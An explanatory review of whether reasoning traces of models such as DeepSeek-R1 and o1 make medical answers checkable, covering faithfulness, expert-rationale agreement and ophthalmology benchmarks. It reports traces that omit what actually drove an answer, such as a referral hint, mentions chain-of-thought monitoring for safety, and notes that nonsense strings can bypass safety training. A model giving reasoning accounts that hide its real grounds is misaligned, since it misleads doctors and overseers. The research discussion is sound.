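# Whether reasoning traces make language models' answers checkable, and how they are tested against expert rationales

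## What a reasoning model shows and what there is to check

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write intermediate steps before its final answer. OpenAI's o1 series was an early example. The intermediate steps make up the reasoning trace, which can run from a few sentences to many pages.

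Reasoning traces are appealing in medicine because a doctor who sees the steps behind a diagnosis might find the one that is wrong. With only the diagnosis, the doctor must accept it or work through the case again. *Critique of impure reason*, a review of medical language models in the journal eLife, separates the reasoning outcome (the conclusion) from the reasoning behaviour (the flow of logic that leads there), and criticises most evaluations for measuring only the outcome. How the model came to write a trace partly determines whether the trace is the direct view of this behaviour that it appears to be.

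### How training on answers produces long traces

Older language models could write step-by-step text if users asked for it, whereas reasoning models write it because their training favoured it. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that several of the clinician studies used, is a useful example because its developers published their training method in detail. Other developers' methods may differ.

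DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, first built an experimental version called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model produces attempts and a score decides which of them become more likely. For each question, in fields such as mathematics, coding and logic, R1-Zero wrote 16 attempts. Fixed rules gave each attempt two rewards of equal weight. One was for a correct final answer, such as a number that matched the key or code that passed its tests. The other was for putting the reasoning between a pair of markers. The training procedure then compared each attempt's reward, r, with those of its group:

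A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes an attempt more likely if its A is positive and less likely if its A is negative. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts reach the right answer and all 16 use the markers properly. Each right attempt then gets an A of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. This value applies to the whole attempt, so a trace with a false step that still ends on the right answer gets the same +1.7 as a sound one.

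Although this scheme did not reward length, R1-Zero's traces grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens (words or fragments of words) while its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The longer traces included second looks at earlier steps, alternative approaches and, from a certain point in training, many more uses of the word "wait".

The extra text arguably helps the model reach its answer. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that a model performs only a limited computation in a single pass, so a problem that needs an unpredictable number of steps requires written intermediate results that later computation can build on. But a trace can help produce the answer without every sentence accurately describing how it did so, and neither of R1-Zero's rewards measured this accuracy.

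The released model, R1, went through more training stages than R1-Zero, whose traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. Human annotators rewrote some of those traces in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek-AI also added a reward for keeping the trace in one language, which slightly reduced performance. It based the helpfulness reward only on the text after the trace, and the harmlessness reward on both the trace and that text. For some training examples, a language model judged outputs against a reference answer and was told to consider the reasoning as well as the conclusion. This comes closest to a check on the trace, but it tests whether the reasoning is right, not whether it reports what produced the answer. DeepSeek-AI concedes that the first-person style, which it engineered largely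 for the user's experience, may elicit "unwarranted trust".

Three quarters of the roughly 805,000 examples in R1's main fine-tuning set were mathematics or code, and the published breakdown has no medical category. The traces that clinicians read therefore follow patterns the model learned mostly from problems whose answers a program can verify.

### The texts around an answer

A user may see up to three kinds of text from a reasoning model. The trace is the full intermediate text. The summary is a shortened version that some providers show instead of the trace. The stated justification is the reasoning that the final answer usually includes. Papers use these terms differently. DeepSeek-AI, for example, uses "summary" for the text that follows the trace, which is called the stated justification here.

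A model's reasoning trace and its visible response can differ in substance. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, planted misleading sentences in medical questions and found that the traces mentioned those sentences far more often than the visible responses did. An overseer who reads only the response can therefore miss these mentions.

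An expert rationale is a human specialist's written explanation of why an answer is correct, and researchers use it as a reference.

An invented case shows all four. A 66-year-old woman has had severe pain in her right eye since the evening, with blurred vision and haloes around lights. The eye is red. Its pupil is mid-dilated and barely reacts to light. The pressure is 54 mmHg in the right eye and 15 in the left, where the normal range is about 10 to 21. The question asks for the most likely diagnosis, and the model answers "acute angle-closure glaucoma", a sudden rise in eye pressure that occurs when the iris blocks the channel through which fluid drains. The answer is correct. A specialist might justify it in five points:

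1. Sudden pain in one red eye with a pressure of 54 mmHg means an acute rise in pressure.
2. The haloes and blurred vision fit a cornea swollen by that pressure.
3. A mid-dilated pupil that hardly reacts fits an iris that is holding fluid back and closing the drainage angle.
4. Anterior uveitis, an inflammation inside the front of the eye, is the main alternative, but it usually makes the pupil small.
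5. A special contact lens lets the examiner confirm that the angle is closed, and treatment to lower the pressure should not wait.

The model's trace, much shorter than a real one:

> The patient has one painful red eye with a pressure of 54. That is very high, so the pressure has gone up suddenly. Haloes suggest a swollen cornea. Could this be uveitis? It also gives a red, painful eye, and it can raise the pressure. Wait, the pupil is mid-dilated, and in uveitis it is usually small. Angle closure fits better.

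The summary that a provider might show in its place:

> Reviewed the eye symptoms and the raised pressure, and identified acute angle closure as the best fit.

And the stated justification:

> The most likely diagnosis is acute angle-closure glaucoma. Sudden pain, haloes, a mid-dilated pupil and a pressure of 54 mmHg are typical, because the iris is stopping fluid from draining out of the eye.

Uveitis appears in the trace but not in the summary. The justification includes the specialist's third point, the blocked drainage, which is missing from the trace. A doctor who saw only the summary and the justification would not learn that a second diagnosis had come up, or what had counted against it.

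### Four questions inside "checkable"

People who call a trace checkable may mean any of four things:

- Are the steps true?
- Do they agree with an expert rationale?
- Did they produce the answer?
- Do they help a reader catch an error?

Truth covers both facts and inferences. In *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) propose checking whether the record supports each claim about the patient and whether each inference is clinically defensible on the evidence so far. Nobody has yet validated their rubric. If the red-eye trace had stated that the cornea looked hazy on examination, that claim would fail because the case does not report a hazy cornea, even though one is likely in such a patient. The trace only infers swelling from the haloes, which is acceptable. In *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) add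 coherence, meaning that earlier steps must supply whatever a later step relies on. A trace that adds 42 to 16 without having said where the 42 came from is incoherent even if the sum is right.

Agreement is the extent to which a trace contains the same reasons as an expert rationale. *MedGuideX* (2026) measures it as reasoning recall, the fraction of a clinician's main steps that appear in the model's text, as judged by another language model. The red-eye trace covers points 1, 2 and 4, so its recall is 3 out of 5. It cites the pupil only as evidence against uveitis, never mentions the blocked drainage, and proposes no examination or treatment.

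Faithfulness concerns whether the steps produced the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define it as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation is an approximation. They also argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality, because a person who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. If they are right, an ophthalmologist who finds the red-eye trace excellent has given evidence that it is plausible, and perhaps true, but not that it is faithful. Testing faithfulness requires an intervention, and Nwadike and colleagues suggest the obvious one, which is to change a step that ought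 to matter and see whether the answer changes.

The last question is whether the reasoning trace helps readers catch wrong answers. To test this, a researcher has to give people a mix of right and wrong answers, with and without the trace, and count the errors they catch.

### How the answers come apart

A trace can consist almost entirely of true steps and still reach a wrong answer. Moëll, Aronsson and Akbar (2025), in *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, ran DeepSeek-R1 on 100 medical exam questions. It got 93 right, and a clinician among the authors read the reasoning behind the seven errors. In one, a patient had a blocked artery in a limb. R1's trace identified the blockage, named the irregular heartbeat that was the likely source of the clot, and stressed how urgent it was to restore blood flow. It then chose surgery, but the correct answer was the step before surgery, a heparin drip to stop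 further clotting. Someone who checks that trace sentence by sentence will find little to correct, because the fault lies in what it leaves out. Another error came from a single false statement that a biochemist could identify. R1 correctly identified the enzyme hexokinase but gave it a high maximum rate when the rate is low, which led to the wrong option.

Agreement with the specialist is also different from truth. Every sentence of the red-eye trace is true, yet it misses two of the specialist's five points. A longer trace could make all five and add that drops to widen the pupil will relieve the blockage. Its recall would be perfect, but the added step is false and dangerous, since widening the pupil can help to keep the angle shut. Recall measures only how much of the reference a trace includes, so it doesn't penalise errors outside the reference. *OpenMedReason* (2026) goes somewhat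 further. It turns the reference into a checklist and multiplies how much of it a trace covers by how correctly the trace states those items, so a trace that repeats the right headings with wrong content scores low. The checklist also gives credit for valid reasoning in different words, which matters because two good doctors may argue for the same diagnosis differently.

A model's stated reasons may be true and agree with an expert's without having affected its answer. Suppose the referring doctor in the red-eye case had written, "I suspect angle closure." The model might take its answer from that note and still write the same trace, word for word, about pressure, haloes and pupil. It might have given the same answer if the pupil had been small and the pressure normal. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) makes the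 general point that an output may be complete and free of errors even though the reasons it gives played no part in producing the answer. There is also evidence for this concern. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies of unreliable rationales, and *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) reports a small test in which deleting the concepts that models cited usually left the answer unchanged.

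A faithful trace can also be wrong about medicine. Suppose the model chose angle closure because it relied on the false claim that uveitis never raises eye pressure, and the trace included that claim. The trace would then accurately report faulty reasoning, even though the diagnosis was correct. This is arguably the more useful kind of mistake for a doctor, since the false claim is visible in the trace and could harm another patient.

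An explanation can help readers spot a system's errors without showing how the system reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights parts of its input as the supposed grounds for its output. It highlights random content words when the output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would get better at spotting errors, because the explanations look better when the answers are right, but the highlighting has nothing to do with how the system decided. The same could be true of a medical model whose justifications happened to read smoothly when it was right and awkwardly when it was wrong.

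A trace can be true and faithful and still not help its reader. It may be too long for anyone in an emergency department to finish, or it may leave out something that only a specialist would notice was missing. It may also persuade the reader of a wrong answer. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as being convincing about a prediction, regardless of whether the model was correct. If the red-eye patient actually had uveitis, a fluent paragraph on angle closure could make the doctor less likely to look again than the diagnosis alone would.

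## Four views of what a reasoning trace is worth

Suppose a doctor reads the red-eye trace and is satisfied that it dealt properly with uveitis. Researchers disagree about what she has learned. Some would say she has checked the diagnosis, and others that she has read a plausible text that reveals little about where the diagnosis came from. A third group treats the trace as partial evidence, better for some tasks than for others. A fourth ignores the trace's origin and grades it as a teacher would grade a trainee's notes. The groups disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest, because each concedes a good deal to the others.

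### The trace as something to audit

Moëll and colleagues present DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning as an answer to the black-box problem, the complaint that nobody can see how a deep learning system gets from its input to its output. Their argument runs roughly as follows, with the third premise implicit in their method:

1. Medicine cannot safely use a system whose outputs doctors do not understand.
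2. A reasoning model writes out the facts and inferences that lead to its answer.
3. Doctors know how to judge facts and inferences of this kind.
4. So a doctor who follows the trace can evaluate the answer and, if it is wrong, find the gap in knowledge or the faulty inference behind it.

They expect these errors to be useful beyond a single patient's case. A developer could see what training data a model lacks, and if models make the same mistakes as people, medical schools could learn something about how to train physicians.

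Moëll and colleagues describe the case of a three-week-old baby who was vomiting bile. In its trace, the model settled on the correct option, an abnormal migration of part of the pancreas in the embryo, but it then wrongly answered that the first part of the bowel had failed to open. A doctor who saw the trace as well as the answer might have noticed the mismatch. The researchers therefore want clinicians to have both, and they consider R1's visible reasoning an advantage over OpenAI's o1 and o3, which hide theirs.

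The same case is also evidence against their view. If the trace ended on one option and the model chose another, the trace did not determine the answer, so premise 2 fails for that question. They also describe the case inconsistently. Elsewhere in the paper they class the error as anchoring, meaning that the model fixed on the blocked bowel too early, which is hard to reconcile with a trace that ended on the pancreas. They had plenty of time to study seven wrong answers, and a doctor on a busy ward may not read a trace any more consistently.

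A defender of auditing can reply that the trace's origin hardly matters. A mathematician can check a proof without knowing how its author found it. Likewise, if a model copied a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and then justified it with textbook medicine, the justification could still help a doctor verify the diagnosis. I think this reply is partly right, but a clinical argument, unlike a proof, rarely contains everything its conclusion needs. A finding the trace leaves out may overturn the diagnosis, so the doctor has to check the trace against the patient's record as well as her own knowledge.

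MedR-Bench is a set of patient cases that Qiu and colleagues drew from published case reports. Each case comes with reference reasoning, which makes auditing more systematic. Jiang and colleagues regard MedR-Bench as a partial proxy for reasoning quality, not a test of faithfulness.

Moëll and colleagues similarly concede that it is speculative to attribute human errors such as anchoring to a language model, and they say the biases they found depend on their analysis of the text. This leaves open whether "anchoring" describes anything in the model's computation.

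### The trace as plausible text

Much of the opposing literature uses "chain of thought" to mean any step-by-step text that a model writes before it answers, including the traces of reasoning models and the steps that older models wrote on request. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that this text is not sufficient to explain an answer. They surveyed recent papers and found that the claim that it makes a model interpretable was more common in medical work than in the field as a whole.

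On one view, a faithful chain of thought must meet three conditions. Its steps must be sound by the standards of the subject. They must be causally relevant, meaning that replacing a step with its opposite would change the answer. They must also be complete, meaning that they disclose everything that mattered to the conclusion. For example, a model might diagnose angle closure in a patient with a red eye and describe the pupil as "mid-dilated" in its trace. If someone changed "mid-dilated" to "small" and the model still diagnosed angle closure, the sentence about the pupil would fail on relevance. If the model had taken its diagnosis from the referring doctor's note without mentioning the note, the trace would fail on completeness.

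They use "faithful" more strictly than Jacovi and Goldberg do. A trace that accurately reflected a model's false belief about uveitis would not count as faithful in their sense, because the step is unsound.

Barez and colleagues expect reasoning traces to fail as explanations mainly because the transformer, the network design behind current language models, processes information in many components at once. A model asked to divide 24 by 3 may recall the result, recognise 24 from the eight times table and compute the division at the same time, while its text describes a single procedure that matches at most one of these routes. Any of these routes may be enough to produce the answer, so the model may still give it after a researcher deletes the step that supposedly led to it. They conclude that the text typically omits influential factors and is a partial rationalisation after the fact.

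This argument is strongest for what happens within a single pass through the network. A long trace takes thousands of passes, and each word the model writes becomes input for the next. Nwadike and colleagues' point about problems that need written intermediate results applies here, and Barez and colleagues acknowledge it as an alternative view. They also note that much of the evidence on internal mechanisms comes from smaller models. Redundant routes are another problem for their test of relevance, because a step may have contributed to an answer that another route would have produced without it.

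Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, go further and ask researchers to stop calling this text "reasoning" or "thinking". They prefer "intermediate tokens". They point out that rewards like R1-Zero's do not depend on whether the text before the answer is a valid argument. That text sounds like a person thinking because the model learned from what people wrote. A person who says "aha" may have had a sudden realisation, but when a model writes it, they argue, the only difference to its next step is one more word in its input.

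They speculate that the reasoning text works as an addition to the prompt that happens to make the right answer more likely. Such an addition needn't be readable. For example, strings of characters that mean nothing to a person can bypass a model's safety training. They conclude that trust should come from verifying the answer itself, and that developers who make the text look more human invite false trust.

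A later paper co-authored by Kambhampati draws a narrower conclusion. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on artificial school mathematics problems. A program could check whether each step of a trace used the right quantities and did the arithmetic correctly. On problems like those in training, correct answers nearly always came with valid traces. On harder problems they often did not, and many of the invalid traces contained correct arithmetic on the wrong quantities, which a quick reader would probably miss. Puduppully and colleagues note that an invalid trace does not rule out useful reasoning inside the model, and that they did not measure faithfulness. Their models are also very different from the ones doctors use. Still, the result shows that a correct answer does not guarantee a valid trace, even after training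 only on valid ones.

The advice to verify the answer is harder to follow in medicine than in mathematics. A program can check a path through a maze, but no such program exists for most diagnoses. An examination of the drainage angle would settle the red-eye case, though other patients may wait weeks for a decisive test or never have one. If verifying the answer means working through the case again, the trace no longer saves the doctor effort, which was its appeal.

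Both groups limit their criticism of traces. Barez and colleagues want people to keep using them for communication, and list expert verification and debugging among their benefits. They don't require a trace to match the internal computation one to one. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that intermediate tokens can have a meaning that people can interpret, but argue that users can't rely on this because the tokens need not have one. They also exempt research on how the tokens help the model, as well as commands that a model sends to outside tools, which must be meaningful for the tools to process them.

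### The trace as partial evidence

Jacovi and Goldberg's view that faithfulness is a matter of degree supports a more moderate position. They thought a pass-or-fail standard was unrealistic and of little practical use. If they are right, traces may be worth reading even if some omit a cause, depending on how much they reveal and for which kind of task.

A trace's worth may depend on whether the model needed it to reach the answer. On a hard problem the written steps may be part of the computation, whereas on an easy one the model may already have the answer before it writes them. Barez and colleagues accept that this is a reason to assess faithfulness task by task. The mathematics experiments by Puduppully and colleagues give this view some support. Models trained on traces from other problems answered short problems well, but on long ones they did little better than always guessing the same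 answer. Lightly scrambling the training traces did almost no harm, but heavier scrambling made the models worse. So the content of a trace seems to matter more as the problem gets longer, though it does not have to form a valid argument.

If this carries over to medicine, which should not be assumed, doctors would learn least about the model from the traces that look most familiar. The model may not need written steps to diagnose a textbook case of angle closure, so its trace could contribute little to the answer. It is more likely to need them to calculate a drug dose that depends on weight, kidney function and two interacting medicines.

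Much of the case against traces comes from hint tests, in which a researcher plants a cue in the question and checks whether the trace mentions the cue when the model follows it. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a trace that omits the cue may be incomplete without being unfaithful. They accept Barez and colleagues' premise that the computation is spread across many components, but draw nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that any prose account of such a computation has to compress it, so one missing cause is unsurprising and proves little about the causes the account does include.

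Zaman and Srivastava add that a cue can act through a trace that never mentions it, though they do not claim that all traces are faithful. The referring doctor's "I suspect angle closure" might lead the model to discuss the pressure and the pupil at length, and those sentences might then lead to the answer. In that case the trace did help to produce the diagnosis. This fairly corrects the claim that such traces play no part in the answer, but the doctor reading the trace still does not learn that a colleague's hunch had influenced the diagnosis. For her purposes, leaving out a decisive cause is a serious fault, whether researchers call it unfaithfulness or incompleteness.

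AI safety researchers have a different use for partial evidence. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend that developers invest in monitoring traces alongside existing safety methods. They warn that the opportunity may be fragile and ask developers to consider how their decisions affect it. Kambhampati and colleagues take this warning as support for their own position: if even advocates of monitoring think the connection between trace and answer needs protection, users can hardly depend on it. The reply must be that the connection still exists, and a monitor can be worth having even if it catches only some dangerous behaviour. But a doctor has to decide about one patient, and knowing that traces are "partly informative" does not tell her what to do about this one. Those who hold the moderate view still need to explain when a trace deserves weight.

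### The trace as a written document

Jiang and colleagues set the question of origin aside. Their review covers medical education, tests of medical language models and general methods for grading long texts. The object they want to grade is "expressed" clinical reasoning, which means what a response shows, given a defined task and a defined body of evidence. Their case can be put like this:

1. A correct answer does not show that the reasoning offered for it was sound, so grading answers is not enough.
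2. Medical teachers already have tools for grading written reasoning. Revised-IDEA, for example, scores a trainee's admission note on its summary of the case, its list of possible diagnoses, its explanation and its alternatives.
3. An assessor who has the patient's record can judge these qualities in a model's text without knowing how the model produced it.
4. So expressed reasoning is a legitimate thing to grade, as long as nobody takes the grade as evidence of faithfulness.

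This applies equally to a trace, a summary and a stated justification. Jiang and colleagues propose to score completeness and correctness separately, and to cap the score if a response omits something critical to safety. For example, a response that diagnosed angle closure with excellent reasoning but did not call for urgent treatment could not score above the cap.

Jiang and colleagues provisionally divide the field into six dimensions: how a response represents the problem, how it combines information over time, how it handles changed facts, how it weighs diagnoses and treatments, how well it expresses uncertainty, and whether its stated reasoning is faithful. Existing tools cover faithfulness least. The review found only one clinical study that tested it by removing reasoning steps, by Afolabi and colleagues, and that study used multiple-choice questions. The review may have missed others,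 because one person screened the sources and kept no complete log of the search. Jiang and colleagues conclude that filling the gap takes a companion experiment rather than another checklist. They add that even if an intervention changed the answer, that would not by itself prove that the original explanation was faithful.

The teaching tools depend on the assumption that what people write is a meaningful account of how they reasoned, which is doubtful for trainees and more so for models. Some tools also include a score for metacognition, or awareness of one's own thinking, which works only if the speaker is sincerely describing their own doubt. In the red-eye case, an assessor can judge whether "fairly likely" suits the evidence but cannot tell from the text whether the phrase reflects any uncertainty in the model.

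Barez and colleagues worry that plausible text of this kind can mask systematic bias. A model might diagnose angle closure whenever the referral mentions it, and write an excellent justification each time. It would earn full marks for each correct answer. But if a patient's referral was mistaken, the doctor would receive an equally well-written case for the wrong disease. Reading one such justification would not reveal the pattern, though grading enough wrong answers might.

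### Where the views part

The groups first disagree about what agreement with experts shows. Moëll and colleagues treat reasoning like a doctor's as a reason for confidence, while Kambhampati and colleagues would expect the resemblance anyway, since the model learned from human text. Overall similarity to an exam explanation can't settle this, because two texts can share most of their vocabulary and differ on the one inference that matters. A step-by-step comparison is more informative. If agreement with expert rationales fell sharply whenever the answer was wrong, even on unfamiliar cases, the sceptics would have to explain how imitation alone could produce that pattern. Agreement would be much less useful to an auditor if traces leading to wrong answers matched the experts' steps about as well as those leading to right ones.

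Clinicians' ratings of clarity, structure and logic most directly assess the written document. They would support Jiang and colleagues' approach if independent clinicians gave similar scores after correction for chance, and weaken the case for it if not. Barez and colleagues could accept very high ratings without changing their view, since ratings measure plausibility. The ratings could more easily undermine the audit argument, by showing that clinicians rate the reasoning behind wrong answers as highly as the reasoning behind right ones.

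In tests with planted hints, the dispute is over what it means when a model follows a hint but doesn't mention it. If models regularly mentioned the hints they followed, including hints in medical questions, that would weaken the charge that traces leave out what caused the answer. Zaman and Srivastava's defence implies that a model given more attempts at an explanation will mention at least some of the hints it had omitted. If it still omitted them all, however many attempts it had, that would count against their defence.

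In an edit test, researchers change the trace or the case and check whether the reasoning and the answer change too. If the model's answers changed wherever a competent doctor's would, it would be hard to argue that the steps play no part in producing them. Reversing a decisive finding without changing the answer would seriously weaken the audit argument. Deleting a step without changing the answer is weaker evidence, because the model may have reached the same answer another way.

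Summaries matter most to those who want to audit, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not show the full trace. Kambhampati and colleagues treat a summary as a separate text, closer to a justification after the fact than to the tokens that training shaped. An auditor could accept summaries that reliably kept the rejected diagnoses and the doubts, which she needs most. The invented red-eye summary, for example, drops uveitis. Jiang and colleagues' approach could grade a summary as a document whether or not it kept these details.

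The last disagreement is about whether traces help people catch wrong answers, and a result here could change every side's view. If doctors who saw the trace caught more errors than doctors who saw only the answer, without rejecting more correct answers, Kambhampati and colleagues would have to give up the claim that reading the trace mainly creates false trust, even if the trace remained unfaithful. If the doctors who saw the trace instead accepted more wrong answers, the audit argument would fail because the trace had made checking worse, and high marks for the written reasoning would be a reason for concern.

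## Similarity to exam explanations in ophthalmology

Anyone who treats agreement with experts as a reason to trust a model's reasoning has to measure that agreement. The method that takes the least work uses exam questions that already come with written explanations. A model answers each question and explains its choice, and a program calculates how similar the model's explanation is to the exam's. Two large ophthalmology studies from overlapping teams used this method, and their results depend heavily on the similarity formula.

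### Four reasoning models and 5,888 questions

*Benchmarking Next-Generation Reasoning-Focused Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* (Zou, Srinivasan and colleagues, April 2025) compared DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Thinking. The questions came from MedMCQA, a public collection of multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Each question has a correct option and a short explanation, which served as the reference.

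o1 answered 90.2% of the questions correctly and R1 88.8%, a difference of about 80 questions. o1 also had the highest macro-F1 (0.900), a relative of accuracy that gives each answer option equal weight. The order may not hold for other questions. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 outperforms Gemini 2.0 Pro, OpenAI o1, and o3-mini*, gave models 130 questions from a Chinese exam for senior ophthalmologists, in Chinese and English, and R1 came out ahead of both OpenAI models.

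For the explanations, Zou and colleagues used five measures of text similarity. These were the leaders:

| Measure | Highest scores |
|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | o3-mini, 0.151 |
| METEOR | o1, 0.232 |
| BERTScore | R1 and o3-mini, 0.673 each |
| BARTScore | R1, −4.105; Gemini, −4.127 |
| AlignScore | o3-mini, 0.181; o1, 0.176 |

R1, o1 and o3-mini each have the best "reasoning" on at least one of the five measures, and Gemini is a close second on one. o3-mini ranks first most often, although o1 and R1 had the highest accuracy.

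Two board-certified ophthalmologists also assessed the clarity, completeness and structure of the models' responses to questions about differential diagnosis (the list of conditions that could explain a patient's findings). They found that R1 and Gemini tended to give detailed, comprehensive intermediate reasoning, while o1 and o3-mini gave summarised justifications.

### What the five measures compute

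ROUGE-L looks for the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has L words, then:

precision P = L / (words in the model's text)

recall R = L / (words in the reference)

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the reference is "the pressure is raised" and the model writes "the pressure is not raised". All four words of the reference appear in order in the model's five, so precision is 4/5 = 0.8, recall is 4/4 = 1.0, and F1 is 1.6/1.8, or about 0.89. This answer contradicts the reference but scores close to the maximum. The answer "ocular tension is high" means the same as the reference but shares only the word "is" with it, so its F1 would be 0.25.

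ROUGE-L also depends on length. If a model's 200-word explanation contains a 20-word reference verbatim, recall is perfect but precision is 0.1, so F1 is only 0.18, which is still higher than the best score in Zou and colleagues' study. A score of 0.15 could therefore come from a long explanation that covers nearly everything in the reference or from a short one that misses most of it.

METEOR also matches words between the two texts, but it counts synonyms and different forms of a word, such as "raise" and "raised", as matches. It combines precision and recall, usually giving recall much more weight, so extra text lowers a model's score less than it does under ROUGE-L. Matching synonyms makes METEOR fairer to a model that writes "high" for "raised", but it doesn't solve the problem of a "not" that reverses a sentence's meaning.

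BERTScore replaces each word or word fragment with a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context. It then pairs each fragment with the most similar one in the other text and averages the similarities. In the pressure example, four of the model's five words have an obvious match, so the contradiction again lowers the score only slightly.

BERTScore values also tend to bunch together well above zero. *DL³M* (2025), which tested 11 models on a medical reasoning task, reports a BERTScore of 78% for o3-mini even though its ROUGE-L was zero. A ROUGE-L of zero means that the texts had no word in common, which is so unlikely for two English explanations that o3-mini's output was probably missing or unusable. If so, an output of no value scored only 10 points below the best model, which reached 88%. The lower limit depends on the language model used to compute BERTScore, so it may be different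 in Zou and colleagues' study. Without knowing the limit for their version, nobody can tell whether their score of 0.673 is good.

BARTScore uses another language model, BART, to estimate how easily one text could be predicted from the other. For a reference of m fragments, the usual formula is:

BARTScore = (1/m) × Σ log p(fragment of the reference | earlier fragments, the model's text)

Scores are negative, and those closer to zero are better. With natural logarithms, R1's −4.105 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1.65% per fragment and Gemini's −4.127 to about 1.61%. The score can be calculated by predicting the reference from the model's text or the model's text from the reference. When the reference is being predicted, a long explanation with plenty of relevant vocabulary improves the score, whether or not it reaches the same conclusion.

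AlignScore comes closest to checking meaning. It uses a model trained to judge, on a scale from 0 to 1, whether one text supports the claims in another, so it should in principle detect that "not raised" contradicts "raised". It works less well here because the references are short. If a model correctly explains why three options are wrong and the reference discusses only the right one, the reference does not support most of what the model wrote. All four models' low scores may therefore be due more to extra material than to mistakes.

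None of the five measures checks agreement reason by reason. They approximate it through shared words, related meanings or predictability.

### Why o1 came third in an earlier study

*Can OpenAI o1 Reason Well in Ophthalmology?* (Srinivasan, Ai and colleagues, 2025) had already applied the same five measures to 6,990 ophthalmology questions from MedMCQA. It compared the September 2024 preview of o1 with five non-reasoning models.

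| Model | Accuracy | ROUGE-L | METEOR | BERTScore | BARTScore | AlignScore | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (preview) | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.66 | −4.79 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.67 | −4.87 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.67 | −4.95 | 0.19 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.83 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.66 | −4.88 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.66 | −4.95 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
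| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.64 | −4.94 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

o1 was clearly the most accurate but came third on the combined score. Srinivasan and colleagues concluded that its general improvements in reasoning might not extend fully to ophthalmology, and that the specialty might still need its own models.

The combined score does not support that conclusion. It is the average of five measures, each rescaled so that the worst of the six models got 0 and the best got 1. This turns very small differences into large ones. The models' METEOR scores range only from 0.20 to 0.22, so a difference of 0.01 becomes 0.5 after rescaling. o1 trails GPT-4 by 0.02 on the combined score, but recalculating it from the rounded figures in the table reverses their order, with o1 at 0.72 and GPT-4 at 0.70. The unrounded figures presumably support the published ranking, but a ranking that depends on the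 third decimal place is not useful evidence about clinical reasoning.

Differences this small can still be statistically significant with almost 7,000 questions. For ROUGE-L, the standard deviation across questions was about 0.07 for each model, while the best and worst models were 0.04 apart.

Length explains part of o1's result. Srinivasan and colleagues note that o1 tended to write more than the other models and the references, which can lower similarity scores. More than half of the references had fewer than 50 words. On the 1,319 questions with references of at least 100 words, o1 tied for the best ROUGE-L and led on METEOR. Its METEOR score rose from 0.22 to 0.23 and GPT-4's fell from 0.21 to 0.16, although the models themselves had not changed. On AlignScore, o1 remained third even on these questions, so length may not explain the whole result.

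Some references are also too poor to compare with anything. For a question about a boy with chronic uveitis, the "explanation" only lists the answer options. Another consists of the word "Ans." and the name of the correct disease. A sound 100-word explanation that named that disease once would get a ROUGE-L of about 0.04. To limit this problem, Srinivasan and colleagues checked 100 questions whose references explained both the right and the wrong options. The measures disagreed even with these better references. GPT-4o and GPT-4 still beat o1 on ROUGE-L and AlignScore, while o1 still led on BARTScore and METEOR.

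A more useful result for the dispute over agreement comes from the 2,994 questions that all six models answered correctly. If similarity to an expert's explanation were a good sign of a correct answer, GPT-3.5's scores should be much higher on these questions, since it got 42% of the full set wrong. They barely moved:

| GPT-3.5 | All 6,990 questions | The 2,994 that every model got right |
|---|---|---|
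| ROUGE-L | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| METEOR | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| BERTScore | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| BARTScore | −4.95 | −4.77 |
| AlignScore | 0.13 | 0.16 |

Question difficulty confounds this comparison of right and wrong answers, because the second group also contains the easier questions. If anything, though, that should have widened the gap. AlignScore, which is meant to detect unsupported claims, showed the largest relative increase among the four measures that run from 0 to 1. A doctor could hardly tell from the other three that GPT-3.5 had chosen the wrong option.

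The outputs that Srinivasan and colleagues reproduce suggest why. One question concerns a patient with a palsy of the right lateral rectus, the muscle that turns the right eye outward. Both o1 and GPT-4o explained that the weak muscle lets the eye drift inward, that this causes double vision, and that the patient turns the head to compensate. o1 correctly concluded that the head turns to the right, while GPT-4o chose the left. The two explanations share most of their content, and the error that makes GPT-4o's answer wrong is a single word.

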